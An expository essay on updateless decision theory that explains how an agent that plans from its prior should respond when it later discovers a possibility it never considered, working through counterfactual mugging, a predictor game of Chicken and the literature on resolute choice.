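# Updateless decision theory and the discovery of possibilities the agent had not considered

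## Background: plans chosen in advance, and possibilities never conceived of

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice in which an agent chooses the plan that looked best before it learned anything about its situation, and keeps to that plan whatever it later observes. Wei Dai (2009) proposed the theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, to resolve paradoxes in older theories of choice.

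A plan can account only for possibilities the agent had thought of when it made the plan. Suppose the agent later thinks of a new possibility and sees that it would have planned differently had it considered this earlier. The instruction to act on the best plan is then ambiguous, because one plan is best given the possibilities the agent originally considered, and another is best once the new possibility is included.

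### Choosing a policy by the prior

An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it assigns before taking in any evidence about its situation. Its policy is a plan for what to do in every situation it might face. A driver's policy for a crossroads might be to stop on red, go on green, and treat a dead signal as a stop sign.

To rate a policy π, the agent considers each outcome w that might follow from it. It multiplies the utility of that outcome, u(w), a number for how much the agent values it, by the probability of the outcome given the policy, and adds up the results:

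EU(π) = Σ p(w | π) · u(w)

An updateless agent uses its prior to calculate the expected utility of each policy, chooses the policy with the highest expected utility, and follows it from then on. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) call the point from which the agent makes this judgement "time 0". Time 0 need not be the beginning of the agent's existence; in their example it is the start of a single game. An updateful agent, by contrast, revises its probabilities as evidence comes in and uses the revised probabilities to choose each act.

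An updateless agent can still respond to what it sees, despite the name, because a policy can prescribe different acts for different observations, and a good one usually does. Dai illustrates this with an urn containing five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent must state the probability that the next ball is red, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that comes up. The policy with the best average score is to state the fraction of the remaining balls that are red, which is 1/2 at the start, 4/9 after one red ball has been removed, and 3/8 after two. The updateless agent finds these answers by comparing whole policies, but they are the same answers an ordinary Bayesian would give by revising probabilities after every ball.

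There is a simple reason for the agreement. Suppose that what the agent does on making an observation o matters only in the cases where it does observe o, and that its policy has no influence on how likely o is. Then the expected utility of a policy splits into one term for each observation:

EU(π) = Σ p(o) · E[u | o, π(o)]

Here E[u | o, π(o)] is the agent's expected utility if it observes o and responds as the policy prescribes. The agent maximizes the sum by maximizing each term separately, and since p(o) is a constant multiplier, this means choosing the best act given o, as an updateful agent does. The two kinds of agent can choose differently only where the supposition fails. The cases that interest decision theorists are those in which someone reacts to what the agent *would* have done on observing o, even though o never occurs.

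### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov devised a case of this kind in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), and it has become a standard test. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) gives a version with small sums. Omega, a powerful being who predicts the agent perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega works out what the agent would have done on heads, and gives the agent $100 if it would have paid and nothing otherwise. The agent knows these terms and has every reason to believe them.

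Judged before the toss, the policy of paying is worth

½ × (−$10) + ½ × $100 = $45

and the policy of refusing is worth nothing. Now let the coin land heads. An updateful agent raises its probability for heads to 1, notices that the $100 belonged to a toss that did not happen, and sees a choice between losing $10 and losing nothing. It refuses. The updateless agent still rates the two policies by the prior, in which heads and tails have equal weight, and it pays.

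Nesov's figures were $100 and $10,000, so a policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950 before the coin is tossed. In his story, the agent hears of the game only after the coin has landed. By then it is too late to give himself a reason to pay by signing a contract with a third party, under which he would forfeit $1,000 if he refused Omega. An updateless agent does not need the contract, because it acts as though it had already made every commitment it would have wanted to make.

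Readers of Nesov's post disagreed about whether paying is rational, and the disagreement is still unresolved. One objected that the coin has landed, the game will never recur, and handing over the money cannot now bring any more in. Another replied that anyone who wants to be the sort of person who does X when Y happens had better do X when Y happens. The reply has some force, but the objector can grant that it was worth *being* a payer before the toss and still deny that this is a reason to pay after it. They disagree about whether the act should be judged from the standpoint before the evidence or the one after. A defender of updatelessness chooses the earlier standpoint. This will matter later in the report, because an agent at the earlier standpoint may be unaware of some possibilities as well as not knowing how a coin will land.

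Whether the agent should plan to pay also depends on which possibilities its prior includes. In the discussion under Nesov's post, a commenter invented No-mega, who asks for nothing and gives a prize to anyone who would have *refused* Omega. If the agent will meet No-mega with probability p and Omega with probability 1 − p, and No-mega's prize is also $100, then paying Omega is worth $45 × (1 − p), since No-mega gives a payer nothing, and refusing is worth $100 × p. The two are equal at p = 9/29, or about 0.31. Another commenter worked out this threshold for stakes in the same proportion. An agent should plan to refuse if it thinks No-mega is likelier than that, but it will plan to pay if it has never thought of No-mega.

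### One action at a time, or the whole policy at once

In Dai's first version of the theory, now known as UDT 1.0, the agent chooses an output for the input it has received, rather than a whole policy. Dai pictured the agent as a computer program whose input consists of all its memories and sensory data. The agent considers the various programs that the universe might be, some of which run the agent's own program, and how each would unfold under each possible output. It keeps even the universes where that input never occurs, though they affect the comparison only if its output makes a difference to them. In counterfactual mugging, the tails world counts because Omega's prediction there depends on how the agent would respond to heads.

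In symbols, UDT 1.0 tells an agent who observes o to take the action a that maximises

E[u | on observing o, I do a]

where the expectation comes from the prior. The formula takes one observation at a time and leaves the agent to guess what it would do at the others, which can go wrong when several of its own choices have to match. Demski and colleagues give an example with two buttons. Someone asks the agent to press either a red button or a green one, then erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is now the second round, and asks again. The agent receives $10 if it pressed green both times, $5 if it pressed red both times, and otherwise nothing. It knows these payoffs throughout.

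Pressing green in both rounds is best. But let q be the probability the agent assigns, in one round, to choosing green in the other. Pressing green is then worth $10 × q and pressing red is worth $5 × (1 − q), so green is better only if q is more than 1/3. If the agent's prior puts q at 0.2, green is worth $2 and red is worth $4, so the agent presses red. If it reasons the same way in both rounds, it gets $5 instead of $10. This happens because the agent knows which round it is in and so faces two distinct observations. If the rounds looked exactly alike, a single choice would apply to both, and UDT 1.0 would pick green.

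Dai published the repair in February 2010, as UDT 1.1. The agent now maximises over policies,

E[u | my policy is π]

and then does whatever the winning policy prescribes for the observation it has actually made. With two buttons and two rounds there are four policies, worth $10, $5, $0 and $0, and the agent chooses the first. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, a short formal restatement of both versions, points out that the calculation in UDT 1.1 does not depend on any input at all. Once the agent has found the best policy, it need only remember it and look up the answer.

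Demski and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a powerful agent this way, since a realistic agent has to do some fresh thinking when a situation arises. UDT 1.1 is still the cleaner of the two as an account of what the agent should aim for, and Macé and colleagues likewise define an updateless choice as a choice among whole policies. But if the agent makes all its decisions at time 0, they depend entirely on the possibilities it was aware of then.

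### Updatelessness without UDT

Macé and colleagues distinguish updatelessness, a way of planning, from UDT, a particular theory that uses it. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) shows that an agent can be updateless without following UDT. Evidential and causal decision theory differ over what counts as a consequence of an act. An evidential agent treats its act as news and prefers the act that would be the best news, while a causal agent considers only what the act would bring about. In the usual form of both theories, the agent takes its observations as given when it calculates expected utility. An agent that leaves the observations out is updateless, whichever view of consequences it started from. LessWrong's reference page, *Updateless Decision Theory*, presents UDT 1.0 as the evidential formula without the observations.

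MacDermott and colleagues illustrate the point with a puzzle about two transparent boxes. One holds $1,000. The other holds $1,000,000 if a reliable predictor expected the agent to take only that box on seeing the money in it, and is otherwise empty. An agent who sees the million and follows ordinary causal or evidential decision theory takes both boxes, because the million is already there and the second box adds $1,000. A predictor who foresees this leaves the million-dollar box empty. An agent who follows an updateless version of causal decision theory takes only the box with the million. This agent still evaluates consequences causally, and only its treatment of observations has changed. A difficulty about planning from a prior therefore affects any updateless agent, whether causal or evidential.

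One attraction of planning this way is dynamic consistency. An agent is dynamically consistent if it later carries out its earlier plan without wishing to depart from it. One test for inconsistency, from LessWrong, is whether an agent given an early chance to commit would ever strictly prefer a different choice from the one it would make in the moment. Some agents are inconsistent because their preferences change over time. A person who is indifferent between $100 in one week and $200 in two weeks may much prefer the $200 when both payments are a year further away.

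In counterfactual mugging the agent's tastes stay fixed, and it departs from its earlier plan only because it updates. An agent who follows evidential decision theory would commit to paying if asked at any time before it learns how the coin fell, but would refuse afterward. An agent who follows causal decision theory would commit only before Omega examines it to make the prediction, because after that its decision can no longer affect the prediction. (Both results assume that the agent gives no probability to being the copy of itself inside Omega's simulation.) An updateless agent's early plan and later act come from the same calculation, so they cannot differ unless something changes that calculation.

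### Uncertainty and unawareness

New evidence does not change an updateless agent's policy, because the policy already contains a response to each observation the agent might make. But the policy can change if the agent discovers that the calculation used to choose it left something out. Macé and colleagues observe that bounded agents, whose powers of thought are limited, may fail to conceive of possibilities relevant to their decisions. They compare such an agent to someone who discovers a crucial rule of a board game midway through playing it.

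Chess offers an example of the difference between uncertainty and unawareness. If a pawn advances two squares from its starting position and lands beside an enemy pawn, that pawn can capture it on the very next move as though it had advanced only one. A player who knows this rule may be uncertain whether her opponent will use it, so she gives the capture some probability, perhaps a low one. A beginner who has never heard of the rule is unaware of the capture, and he never considers it, even as an improbable one, when he works out whether to advance the pawn.

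An agent's awareness state is the set of possibilities it has conceived of, whatever probability it gives them. The agent undergoes awareness growth when it conceives of a possibility that was missing from this set, as the beginner does when his opponent takes the pawn and shows him the rulebook.

Bayesian updating is the usual way to respond to something new, and it cannot deal with this. The standard procedure is to condition on the evidence: the agent rules out whatever the evidence excludes and rescales the probabilities of what remains. Suppose an agent is certain that either X or Y is true, so that p(X or Y) = 1, and it then thinks of Z, which is incompatible with both. The probabilities of incompatible possibilities cannot add up to more than 1. As long as the agent remains certain of "X or Y", then, it must set p(Z) = 0. Conditioning on some evidence E gives

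p(Z | E) = p(Z and E) / p(E)

and since "Z and E" cannot be more probable than Z alone, the top of the fraction is zero for every E. No evidence will ever lift Z off the floor. Evidence that only Z could have produced does not help either, because the agent gives that evidence probability zero too, and the formula asks it to divide zero by zero.

Before the discovery, the prior assigned Z no probability, not even zero. Z gets probability zero when the agent tries to add it without changing its other probabilities. To give Z a probability of 0.2, the agent must lower the probability of "X or Y" from 1 to 0.8, and conditioning never lowers a probability of 1. The agent could have reserved some probability for a catch-all hypothesis, "something I have not thought of", and evidence might then have made the catch-all more probable. But the catch-all has no detailed content, so the agent would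 have little idea which policy would do well if it were true. Macé and colleagues explicitly distinguish the revision they have in mind from conditioning. In their revision, the agent specifies a new prior over an awareness state that includes the new possibility.

These difficulties also affect an updateless agent, even though it does not choose its acts by conditioning. If it pays Omega after the coin lands heads, it can justify paying by explaining that, when it chose its plan, it had already considered heads, weighed the loss against the gain on tails, and decided in favour of paying. It cannot give this justification when it discovers a possibility that it did not consider when choosing the plan.

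The agent who at time 0 had thought only of Omega settled on paying, because that policy was worth $45 and refusing was worth nothing. The coin lands heads, Omega asks for the $10, and the agent thinks of No-mega for the first time. On reflection, it judges that at time 0 it ought to have thought the two beings equally likely to turn up. Under that prior, paying was worth $22.50 and refusing was worth $50. The agent can't appeal to the fact that Omega is the one who turned up, because an updateless agent does not reconsider its policy in light of evidence of that sort. If the agent pays, it acts on a calculation it now regards as defective, but if it refuses, it departs from its plan, which updatelessness was supposed to prevent.

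Macé and colleagues note that planning early makes this predicament more common, because an agent that commits sooner has had less time to think of what matters. They have in mind future AI systems, which might hurry to make commitments before their rivals do. They call an agent closed-mindedly updateless if it ignores the discovery and keeps its original policy, and open-mindedly updateless if it asks what it should have chosen at time 0, had it been aware of the new possibility.

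## How an open-minded agent chooses again: a game of Chicken

In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and each either dares (drives straight on) or swerves. Each driver's favourite outcome is to dare while the other swerves, and a crash is the worst result for both. Macé and colleagues work out what open-mindedness requires in a version of this game where one player foresees exactly what the other will do.

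### Why it pays to be ready to crash

Alice, who lacks foresight, plays against a predictor. The predictor moves first, and Alice sees whether it swerves or dares before she chooses. It has already worked out how she would reply to each move, and it picks the one that gives it the higher payoff. Alice gets 0 if only she dares, −1 if only she swerves, and −10 if both dare and crash. If both swerve, she gets something between −1 and 0, and the exact value doesn't affect the argument. The predictor's payoffs mirror hers.

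Two letters specify a policy for Alice, with d for dare and s for swerve. The first letter is her reply if the predictor swerves, and the second is her reply if it dares. Under ds, for example, she dares if the predictor swerves and swerves if it dares.

| Alice's policy | Predictor's move | Alice's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| dd | swerves | 0 |
| ds | dares | −1 |
| sd | swerves | between −1 and 0 |
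| ss | dares | −1 |

The predictor's move depends only on the second letter of Alice's policy, her reply to a dare. If she would swerve, the predictor dares and gets its best result. If she would dare, the predictor swerves to avoid a crash. Her best policy is therefore dd, always dare.

The policy looks odd because it has Alice answer a dare by crashing, for a payoff of −10, when swerving would give her −1. A driver who waits to see the predictor's move, and then does whatever is best, will swerve if dared. The predictor foresees this and dares her, so she gets −1 every time. Alice gets 0 because the predictor foresees that she would crash if dared, and so doesn't dare her. The puzzle of the two transparent boxes has the same structure. To do as well as Alice, an updateful driver would have to commit herself in advance, for instance by throwing out her steering wheel before the predictor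 studies her.

### A predictor that dares regardless

Now suppose predictors come in two types. The normal type behaves as above. The other type, which Macé and colleagues call crazy, dares regardless of Alice's policy. Alice knows that both types exist but not which one she is facing, and she assigns the crazy type prior probability p.

"Crazy" loosely covers a predictor that dares by mistake or because it wrongly expected Alice to swerve. Macé and colleagues concede that such opponents may be quite unlikely in a game of Chicken. They have bargaining in mind, where the other party may have committed in advance because of an idea of fairness that the agent has never considered. An agent who did not know the idea would see only an opponent who refuses to give way on any terms.

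The crazy type spoils the threat, because a threat works only on someone who responds to it. If Alice always dares, a normal predictor swerves and she gets 0, but a crazy one drives into her and she gets −10:

U(dd) = (1 − p) × 0 + p × (−10) = −10p

If she swerves in reply to a dare, both types dare. The normal one does so because it foresees her swerve, and the crazy one would have done so anyway:

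U(ds) = (1 − p) × (−1) + p × (−1) = −1

The remaining two policies, sd and ss, are no better than dd and ds respectively. Alice does worse with sd than with dd against a normal predictor and just as badly against a crazy one. Both ss and ds give her −1 in every case. So she should always dare if p is below 1/10 and swerve in reply to a dare if p is above 1/10.

The threshold is Alice's loss from swerving divided by her loss from crashing. If she lost 100 in a crash instead of 10, a probability of one in a hundred would be enough to make her swerve. A rather improbable possibility can therefore determine which policy is best, so it matters if Alice has left it out.

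### The discovery

Macé and colleagues focus on the case where Alice has never thought of the crazy type. At time 0, the start of the game, she believes every predictor is normal and adopts the policy of always daring. She is certain that the predictor will swerve, but it then dares.

Her prior gave what she sees probability zero, so conditioning on it would mean dividing zero by zero. Macé and colleagues assume that the dare makes her think of the crazy type. They point out that she might instead have thought, for example, that the predictor really swerved and her senses have deceived her. That would have been a reason to drive on, since a predictor that has swerved cannot hit her. What an agent should do after a surprise depends on which explanation occurs to it, and Macé and colleagues stipulate that explanation in their model.

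In an ordinary game, a player's history is a record of what she has observed and done so far. Here it must also include her awareness state, because Alice might respond differently to the same dare depending on what she has thought of. She has three possible histories:

- h₁: she has seen the predictor swerve, and knows only of the normal type.
- h₂: she has seen the predictor dare, and knows only of the normal type.
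- h₃: she has seen the predictor dare, and knows of both types.

The second of these belongs to the game as Alice first pictured it. She planned for a dare from a normal predictor but never reaches that situation, because any dare in this game makes her aware of the new possibility and takes her to h₃ instead. Macé and colleagues draw the game as two trees, one for her original picture and one that includes the crazy type. They borrow the technique from Heifetz and colleagues' 2013 formalism for games in which a player's awareness can change.

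A policy now has three letters, one for each history. Only two of the eight policies matter, because none of the other six ever beats the better of these two. Under ddd, Alice always dares, even after the discovery. Under dds, she keeps her original replies but swerves at h₃. The predictor is aware of everything from the start, and it foresees how she would act after a discovery she has not yet made. A normal predictor that foresees ddd swerves, and Alice never hears of the crazy type. If it foresees dds, it dares, because the discovery will make her swerve.

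The expected utilities are therefore the same as when she knew of both types from the start:

U(ddd) = −10p
U(dds) = −1

But Alice now has to supply the probability p after the fact. She held no such probability before the game, unlike in the case where she already knew of both types.

### The rule for choosing again

Macé and colleagues say that an agent has open-minded priors if, whenever its awareness grows, it replaces its prior with the one it now thinks it should have had at time 0 over everything it is now aware of. They leave open what makes a prior the right one, and treat the method for setting it as an input to their theory. In their deliberately unrealistic example, an agent divides its probability evenly between the known types, which gives p = 0.5. Another method might give 0.05.

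Because the definition specifies "at time 0", Alice must base p on how probable the crazy type was before anyone had moved. The dare made her think of crazy predictors, and she still takes that possibility into account, but she must not count the dare as evidence that she is facing one.

Macé and colleagues build on this with a rule for acting, which they call ex-ante optimal open-minded updatelessness (EA-OMU), where "ex ante" means "judged beforehand". An agent follows EA-OMU if, each time its awareness grows, it adopts open-minded priors and then starts following the best available policy, judged from time 0 by the revised prior. A policy is available if the acts it prescribes up to now match what the agent has done.

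The last condition can leave the agent with something short of the policy it should have had. Take the agent from the counterfactual mugging who thinks of No-mega only after the coin has landed heads, and who then judges that Omega and No-mega were equally likely to turn up. By that prior, refusing was worth $50 and paying was worth $22.50. Now let Omega collect its $10 in two instalments, and let the idea of No-mega arrive after the agent has handed over the first $5. The policy of refusing outright is no longer available. Suppose that Omega rewards only those who would pay in full and that No-mega rewards everyone else. Then paying one instalment and stopping is worth

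½ × [½ × (−$5) + ½ × $0] + ½ × $100 = $48.75

and paying both is still worth $22.50. An agent who follows EA-OMU stops after the first instalment. It has lost a little for having discovered No-mega late, and the rule does not pretend otherwise.

Only the agent's own acts, not its observations, can make a policy unavailable. In the game of Chicken, Alice has not yet moved when she makes her discovery, so every policy is still open to her. Although the predictor has already dared, the policy ddd still gets full credit for the games in which it would have made a normal predictor swerve. An updateful agent differs in that it would exclude those games.

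A closed-minded Alice keeps her original policy. That policy contains no instruction for h₃, because she could not imagine that situation when she chose it, so she acts there as she had planned to act at h₂, as if the crazy type had never occurred to her. This is not always possible, since a player may discover a rule that forbids the move she had planned. Macé and colleagues do not think this is a serious problem, because she could choose again in the open-minded way in just those cases, or follow the permitted policy closest to her old one. They object to closed-mindedness because it leads to clearly undesirable results when the prior omits something important.

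### Three agents meet a dare

Suppose the predictor has just dared and Alice has just thought of the crazy type. The table shows her reply if she is an updating agent, a closed-minded agent, or an agent who follows EA-OMU. It also shows the expected utility of being an agent who replies that way, judged from time 0 using the revised prior.

| Agent | Reply if p = 0.05 | Worth | Reply if p = 0.5 | Worth |
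|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updating | swerves | −1 | swerves | −1 |
| Closed-minded | dares | −0.5 | dares | −5 |
| EA-OMU | dares | −0.5 | swerves | −1 |

An updating Alice treats the predictor's move as settled. She loses 1 if she swerves and 10 if she drives on, whichever type is in the other car, so she swerves at every value of p. She would have done the same if she had never heard of the crazy type. A closed-minded Alice, by contrast, drives on at every value of p.

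The open-minded Alice changes her reply when p passes 1/10. At p = 0.5 she swerves. An updating agent would swerve because of the dare itself, but the case of p = 0.05 shows that Alice's reason is different. There she drives on, even though she sees the predictor coming straight at her and knows that it may be crazy.

Over a hundred games with p = 0.05, Alice would face about 95 normal predictors and five crazy ones. If she swerves when dared, all hundred predictors dare, and she loses 100 in total. If she never swerves, the 95 normal predictors swerve, and she loses 10 against each of the five crazy ones, or 50 in total. So she should have planned to drive on even if she had known about crazy predictors, and since she judges her policy from time 0, she drives on now.

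If a normal predictor foresees that Alice will drive on, it swerves, and she never learns of the crazy type. So whenever an open-minded Alice with a p of 0.05 does learn of it, she is facing a crazy predictor and will crash. Her policy is justified only by games in which she never learns of it. An agent who pays Omega after heads is in the same position. Open-mindedness does not soften this feature of updatelessness, and anyone who finds it intolerable in the counterfactual mugging will also find it intolerable here.

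It also follows that Alice's choice doesn't depend on how she discovers the possibility. Suppose a friend had told her about crazy predictors the day before the game. At p = 0.5 she would have planned to swerve in reply to a dare, and at p = 0.05 she would have planned to drive on. She responds the same way when the dare itself makes her think of crazy predictors, provided she settles on the same prior both times.

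In this game, closed-mindedness can be a much worse mistake than updating. At p = 0.5, the closed-minded agent expects to lose 4 more than the open-minded one, and the gap grows towards 9 as p approaches 1. The updating agent does worse than the open-minded one only when p is below 1/10, and never by more than 1. These differences depend on the payoffs, which make a crash ten times as bad as a swerve. In a different game, updating could be the worse mistake.

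However, the table does not show that an agent ought to be open-minded, because it compares all three agents using the revised prior. An agent who follows EA-OMU chooses its policy to maximize expected utility on that prior, so neither of the others could score higher. By the prior Alice had at time 0, always daring was worth 0 and no policy was better. Each policy is best by the prior used to choose it, and the dispute is about which prior should count.

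### Deferring to a more aware self

Defenders of EA-OMU justify it as a form of deference. An agent adopting a policy at time 0 can recognize that it has not thought of everything, so it defers to a version of itself that has the same evidence at time 0 but has thought of more possibilities. If Alice discovers the crazy type, she does what that version of her would have decided.

Alice defers to a hypothetical version of herself who has the evidence she had when she made the plan and the ideas she has now. This version of her never existed, because Alice had not thought of crazy predictors when she made the plan, and now that she has, she has also seen the dare. One can fairly ask why this hypothetical Alice should have authority over the real one who made the commitment.

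One answer is that she is the better judge. De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, describes awareness growth as an increase in a person's capacity of discernment. On this view, Alice used to think simply of "the predictor" and can now distinguish two kinds. She can still think of predictors in general, so she can draw every distinction she could before, and one more. That seems a good reason to prefer her judgement.

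But the principle that the better-informed judge should always decide is an equally good reason to update. The Alice who sees the car coming knows everything that the hypothetical Alice knows, and she also knows that the predictor has dared. By this principle she should decide, and she will swerve even at p = 0.05. A defender of EA-OMU has to explain why the agent should act on its new ideas but not on its new evidence.

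I think the best explanation is that discovering an omitted possibility discredits a prior, while new evidence need not. An updateless agent can give this explanation, though it would be out of place coming from an updateful one.

After a coin lands heads, an agent can still think that 1/2 was the right probability for heads before the toss. Likewise, if Alice had always given crazy predictors a probability of 0.05, she can meet one without concluding that 0.05 was wrong, since she expected a crazy predictor in one game out of twenty. But if she had never thought of crazy predictors, she cannot defend her prior this way. She was certain that the predictor was normal, and she now thinks this certainty was a mistake.

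Suppose Alice had hired a chauffeur to play for her and told him to dare no matter what the predictor did. The predictor dares. If the chauffeur swerves because he sees the other car coming, he has let her down, since she foresaw exactly this temptation when she gave the instruction. Now suppose he knows about crazy predictors, realizes that she did not, and believes that half of all predictors are crazy. If he swerves because she would have told him to had she known, he can at least claim to be serving her purpose. On this account, the instruction she would have given has authority because she was trying to choose the policy with the highest expected utility and would have wanted someone to correct an oversight.

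Some critics doubt that Alice should defer to anyone at time 0, however aware, just as one reader of Nesov's post saw no reason to pay Omega once the coin had landed. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, which defends evidential agents who update on evidence about their own place in the world, refines this objection. It accepts that an agent may have good reason to commit itself early and so rule out some later acts. But according to the essay, an agent that still has a decision to make has no reason to decide as if it were still at the earlier standpoint.

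Applied to Alice, the objection becomes a dilemma. If she threw out her steering wheel at time 0, she has nothing left to decide, so an open mind is of no use to her. If she still has the wheel, she can swerve, and the normal predictors that her threat would have deterred are no help to her now. The essay grants that it cannot refute someone who takes updatelessness as a basic principle. The objection counts just as much against closed-mindedness, because a closed-minded Alice also acts on a judgement made at time 0. It therefore gives her no reason to prefer her original prior to the revised one. But the objection does show that the appeal to deference can persuade only those who already accept that acts should be judged from time 0.

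Other critics share that starting point but object that an open-minded agent has abandoned it. In the discussion under *In defense of open minded UDT*, an essay supporting a related proposal, a commenter denied that there is any general way to tell safe updates from unsafe ones. The commenter argued that an agent's endorsed beliefs are one more fact about the world, and that somebody could punish the agent for changing them, just as somebody could punish it for responding to a coin flip. On this view, an agent that revises its prior is not updateless and loses the strategic benefits of not updating. A defender of the essay replied that they were willing to assume this problem doesn't arise, to keep the theory clean, as long as the theory also works tolerably well where the assumption fails.

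That reply concedes a good deal, because the distinction between ideas and evidence explains why Alice might want to treat them differently but doesn't stop other people from exploiting the difference. The commenter's point is that revising has a disadvantage, but it can still be worth doing. At p = 0.5, the −1 that Alice expects from dds already includes the games in which a normal predictor dares because it foresees that she will give way. She accepts those losses because crashing would be worse.

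Another difficulty is that the definition of open-minded priors refers to the prior the agent "should" have had, and some would deny that there is any such thing. An imaginary interlocutor in the essay holds that priors are subjective and that an agent has no choice but to trust its own. If so, the Alice of time 0 made no error that a later Alice could correct. One commenter was unsure that priors are subjective, and thought that finding out what they ought to contain is part of philosophy's work. One of the three originators of open-minded updatelessness added that they had meant to allow two grounds for revising a prior: discovering new possibilities and reflecting on the principles for setting priors. The second ground leaves room for an objective prior, if there is one.

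A subjective view of priors weakens the second ground more than the first. An agent who changes its principles overrules an opinion it used to hold. Alice had no opinion about crazy predictors, so she fills a gap when she gives them a probability p. But this also changes an opinion she did hold, because her probability that the predictor is normal must fall from 1 to 1 − p. A strict defender of the original plan can say that she was entitled to her certainty and acted on it. Alice can answer that she was certain only because she had not thought of the alternative, which is a poor reason to stay certain once she has.

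Alice also cannot settle the matter by asking what she agreed to at time 0, since she could not have agreed to anything about crazy predictors in particular. At most, she could have agreed in general terms to let a more aware self amend the plan. *Transformative Experience, Awareness Growth, and the Limits of Rational Planning* (Steele and Stefánsson 2022) discusses a related claim by the philosopher Laurie Paul that the principles of rational choice give no guidance on many of life's most important decisions, because the person deciding expects one of the options to bring a transformative experience.

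Macé and colleagues conclude that if Alice endorses her revised prior and finds it unacceptable to follow a policy that was not the best one from time 0, she must follow EA-OMU and accept that others will sometimes take advantage of it. Someone who accepts both conditions has no good reason to prefer the original prior just because it came first. But the chauffeur's defence assumed that Alice gave her instruction only to get the policy with the highest expected utility, and that she would have welcomed any correction that helped her do so. She may also have wanted an instruction that nobody would amend, because a predictor gives way only to a driver it is sure will not give way.

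## Consistency: reasons to keep the plan or lock it in

An instruction that nobody will amend is useful outside games of Chicken too, because other people can rely on it, and so can the agent when it makes further plans. Macé and colleagues grant that closed-mindedness is dynamically consistent, whereas an open-minded Alice who decides at time 0 to dare may end up swerving. Philosophers debated the value of consistency long before anyone wrote about updatelessness, and several hold that a rational agent sometimes carries out a plan that no longer looks best.

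### The case for following through

Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle of 1983, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), shows what an agent can gain by being able to rely on itself. A billionaire offers Alice a vial of toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If she intends at midnight to drink it the following afternoon, he will pay her $1 million in the morning. She doesn't have to drink it to keep the money. By the afternoon she will already have the million or not, so drinking would only make her ill. If she foresees this, she will expect not to drink, and then she cannot sincerely intend to. She can get the million only if she can count on herself to follow through later.

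Suppose Alice manages it and wakes up rich. She then realizes that the illness will make her miss a concert, which had not occurred to her. A closed-minded Alice still drinks the toxin. An open-minded Alice does too, because if she had thought of the concert at midnight, she would still have preferred the million, and to get it she would have had to intend to drink. Now suppose she discovers instead that the toxin kills people who take a common medicine that she is taking. Had she known this at midnight, she would have turned the offer down, so an open-minded Alice pours the toxin away, while a closed-minded Alice drinks it.

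Open-mindedness therefore preserves much of the appeal of consistency, since the agent does not drop a plan merely because it has become unpleasant or something new has come up.

Other people may find this less reassuring than Alice does. A business partner cannot know in advance what Alice will think of or how much weight she will give it. If an open-minded Alice promises to deliver goods in June, she is in effect promising to deliver them unless she thinks of something that would have stopped her from promising, so her partner can rely on the promise less. But few partners would want her to deliver the goods after both of them had discovered that the goods were dangerous. They want some exceptions, but they don't want Alice to be the only judge of what counts as one. This gives her a reason to agree on the exceptions with them or let a third party decide, but not a sufficient reason to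 ignore every discovery.

Following through can also be seen as something the agent owes its past self. Edward McClennen calls his version of this idea resolute choice. Jaffray (1999), in *Rational Decision Making With Imprecise Probabilities*, quotes his definition, in which a single agent can reach a cooperative arrangement between its present and future selves that is best for them taken together. Jaffray illustrates the benefit with a man who ranks gambles by the sum of their best and worst outcomes. He prefers one plan at the outset but foresees that he will want to depart from it halfway through. If he plans around this change, he settles for an option that is worse than the original plan whatever happens. He avoids this loss by resolving to carry out the original plan.

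According to the philosopher Adrian Piper's *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, McClennen holds that the later self has an incentive to honour the earlier resolution where doing so is best for the selves jointly. Jaffray imagines the selves holding a conference at the outset, but points out that a future self cannot literally attend. It is represented by the part of the agent's present mind that looks after the interests of that future situation. At time 0, Alice could appoint a representative for the Alice who sees a normal predictor dare, but not for the Alice who knows about crazy predictors, so the latter breaks no agreement of her own when she swerves.

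Jaffray's procedure for reaching agreement also shows how much further an updateless agent goes than an ordinary resolute one. Each self says how much it is willing to lose compared with its own best option, and vetoes any plan that would make it lose more. The agent then picks the best of the remaining plans. If Alice's later self will give up at most 5, it vetoes driving into an oncoming car, which is 9 worse than swerving, and Alice loses the plan that would have deterred the predictor. The agent is sure to keep the plan that looked best at the start only if every self will accept a loss of any size. An updateless agent's selves all do, but McClennen's idea of cooperation allows for compromise, so it does not by itself require anyone to be updateless, let alone closed-minded.

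### Unforeseen information in the philosophy of planning

McClennen built his theory for a conflict that the agent can foresee, with nothing new discovered between planning and acting. In *Connections* (2012), a chapter of his book on dynamic choice, he describes resolute choice as the solution to "a very specific problem", which is that agents who don't evaluate options as expected utility theory requires may plan one thing and later prefer another.

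The theory still bears on discoveries, because McClennen does not think that a plan binds merely because it came first. *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, by Piper, explains that he requires the agent to be able to defend the plan both when making it and when the time comes to act on it. A closed-minded Alice fails this test at p = 0.5, because she can defend her policy only by using a prior she now thinks is mistaken. Piper also reports that McClennen accepts that where an agent made no resolution, what it *would* have resolved if it had considered the matter can be relevant to what it should do now. This is very close to the open-minded rule, although McClennen was writing about choices the agent had not got round to considering, whereas Alice had a policy that seemed to cover every dare.

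David Gauthier, like McClennen, holds that being rational means deliberating in the way that best serves one's concerns, even when this leads to an act that does not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both conclude that someone who planned to drink the toxin must drink it if she did well to adopt the plan. Whether this exempts Alice after she learns about her medicine depends on what "did well" means. Judged by the possibilities she had considered at midnight, she did well to plan on drinking, so she has to drink. Judged by those she considers now, she did badly, because carrying out the plan would kill her, so she is exempt. The instruction to act on the best plan is ambiguous in the same way.

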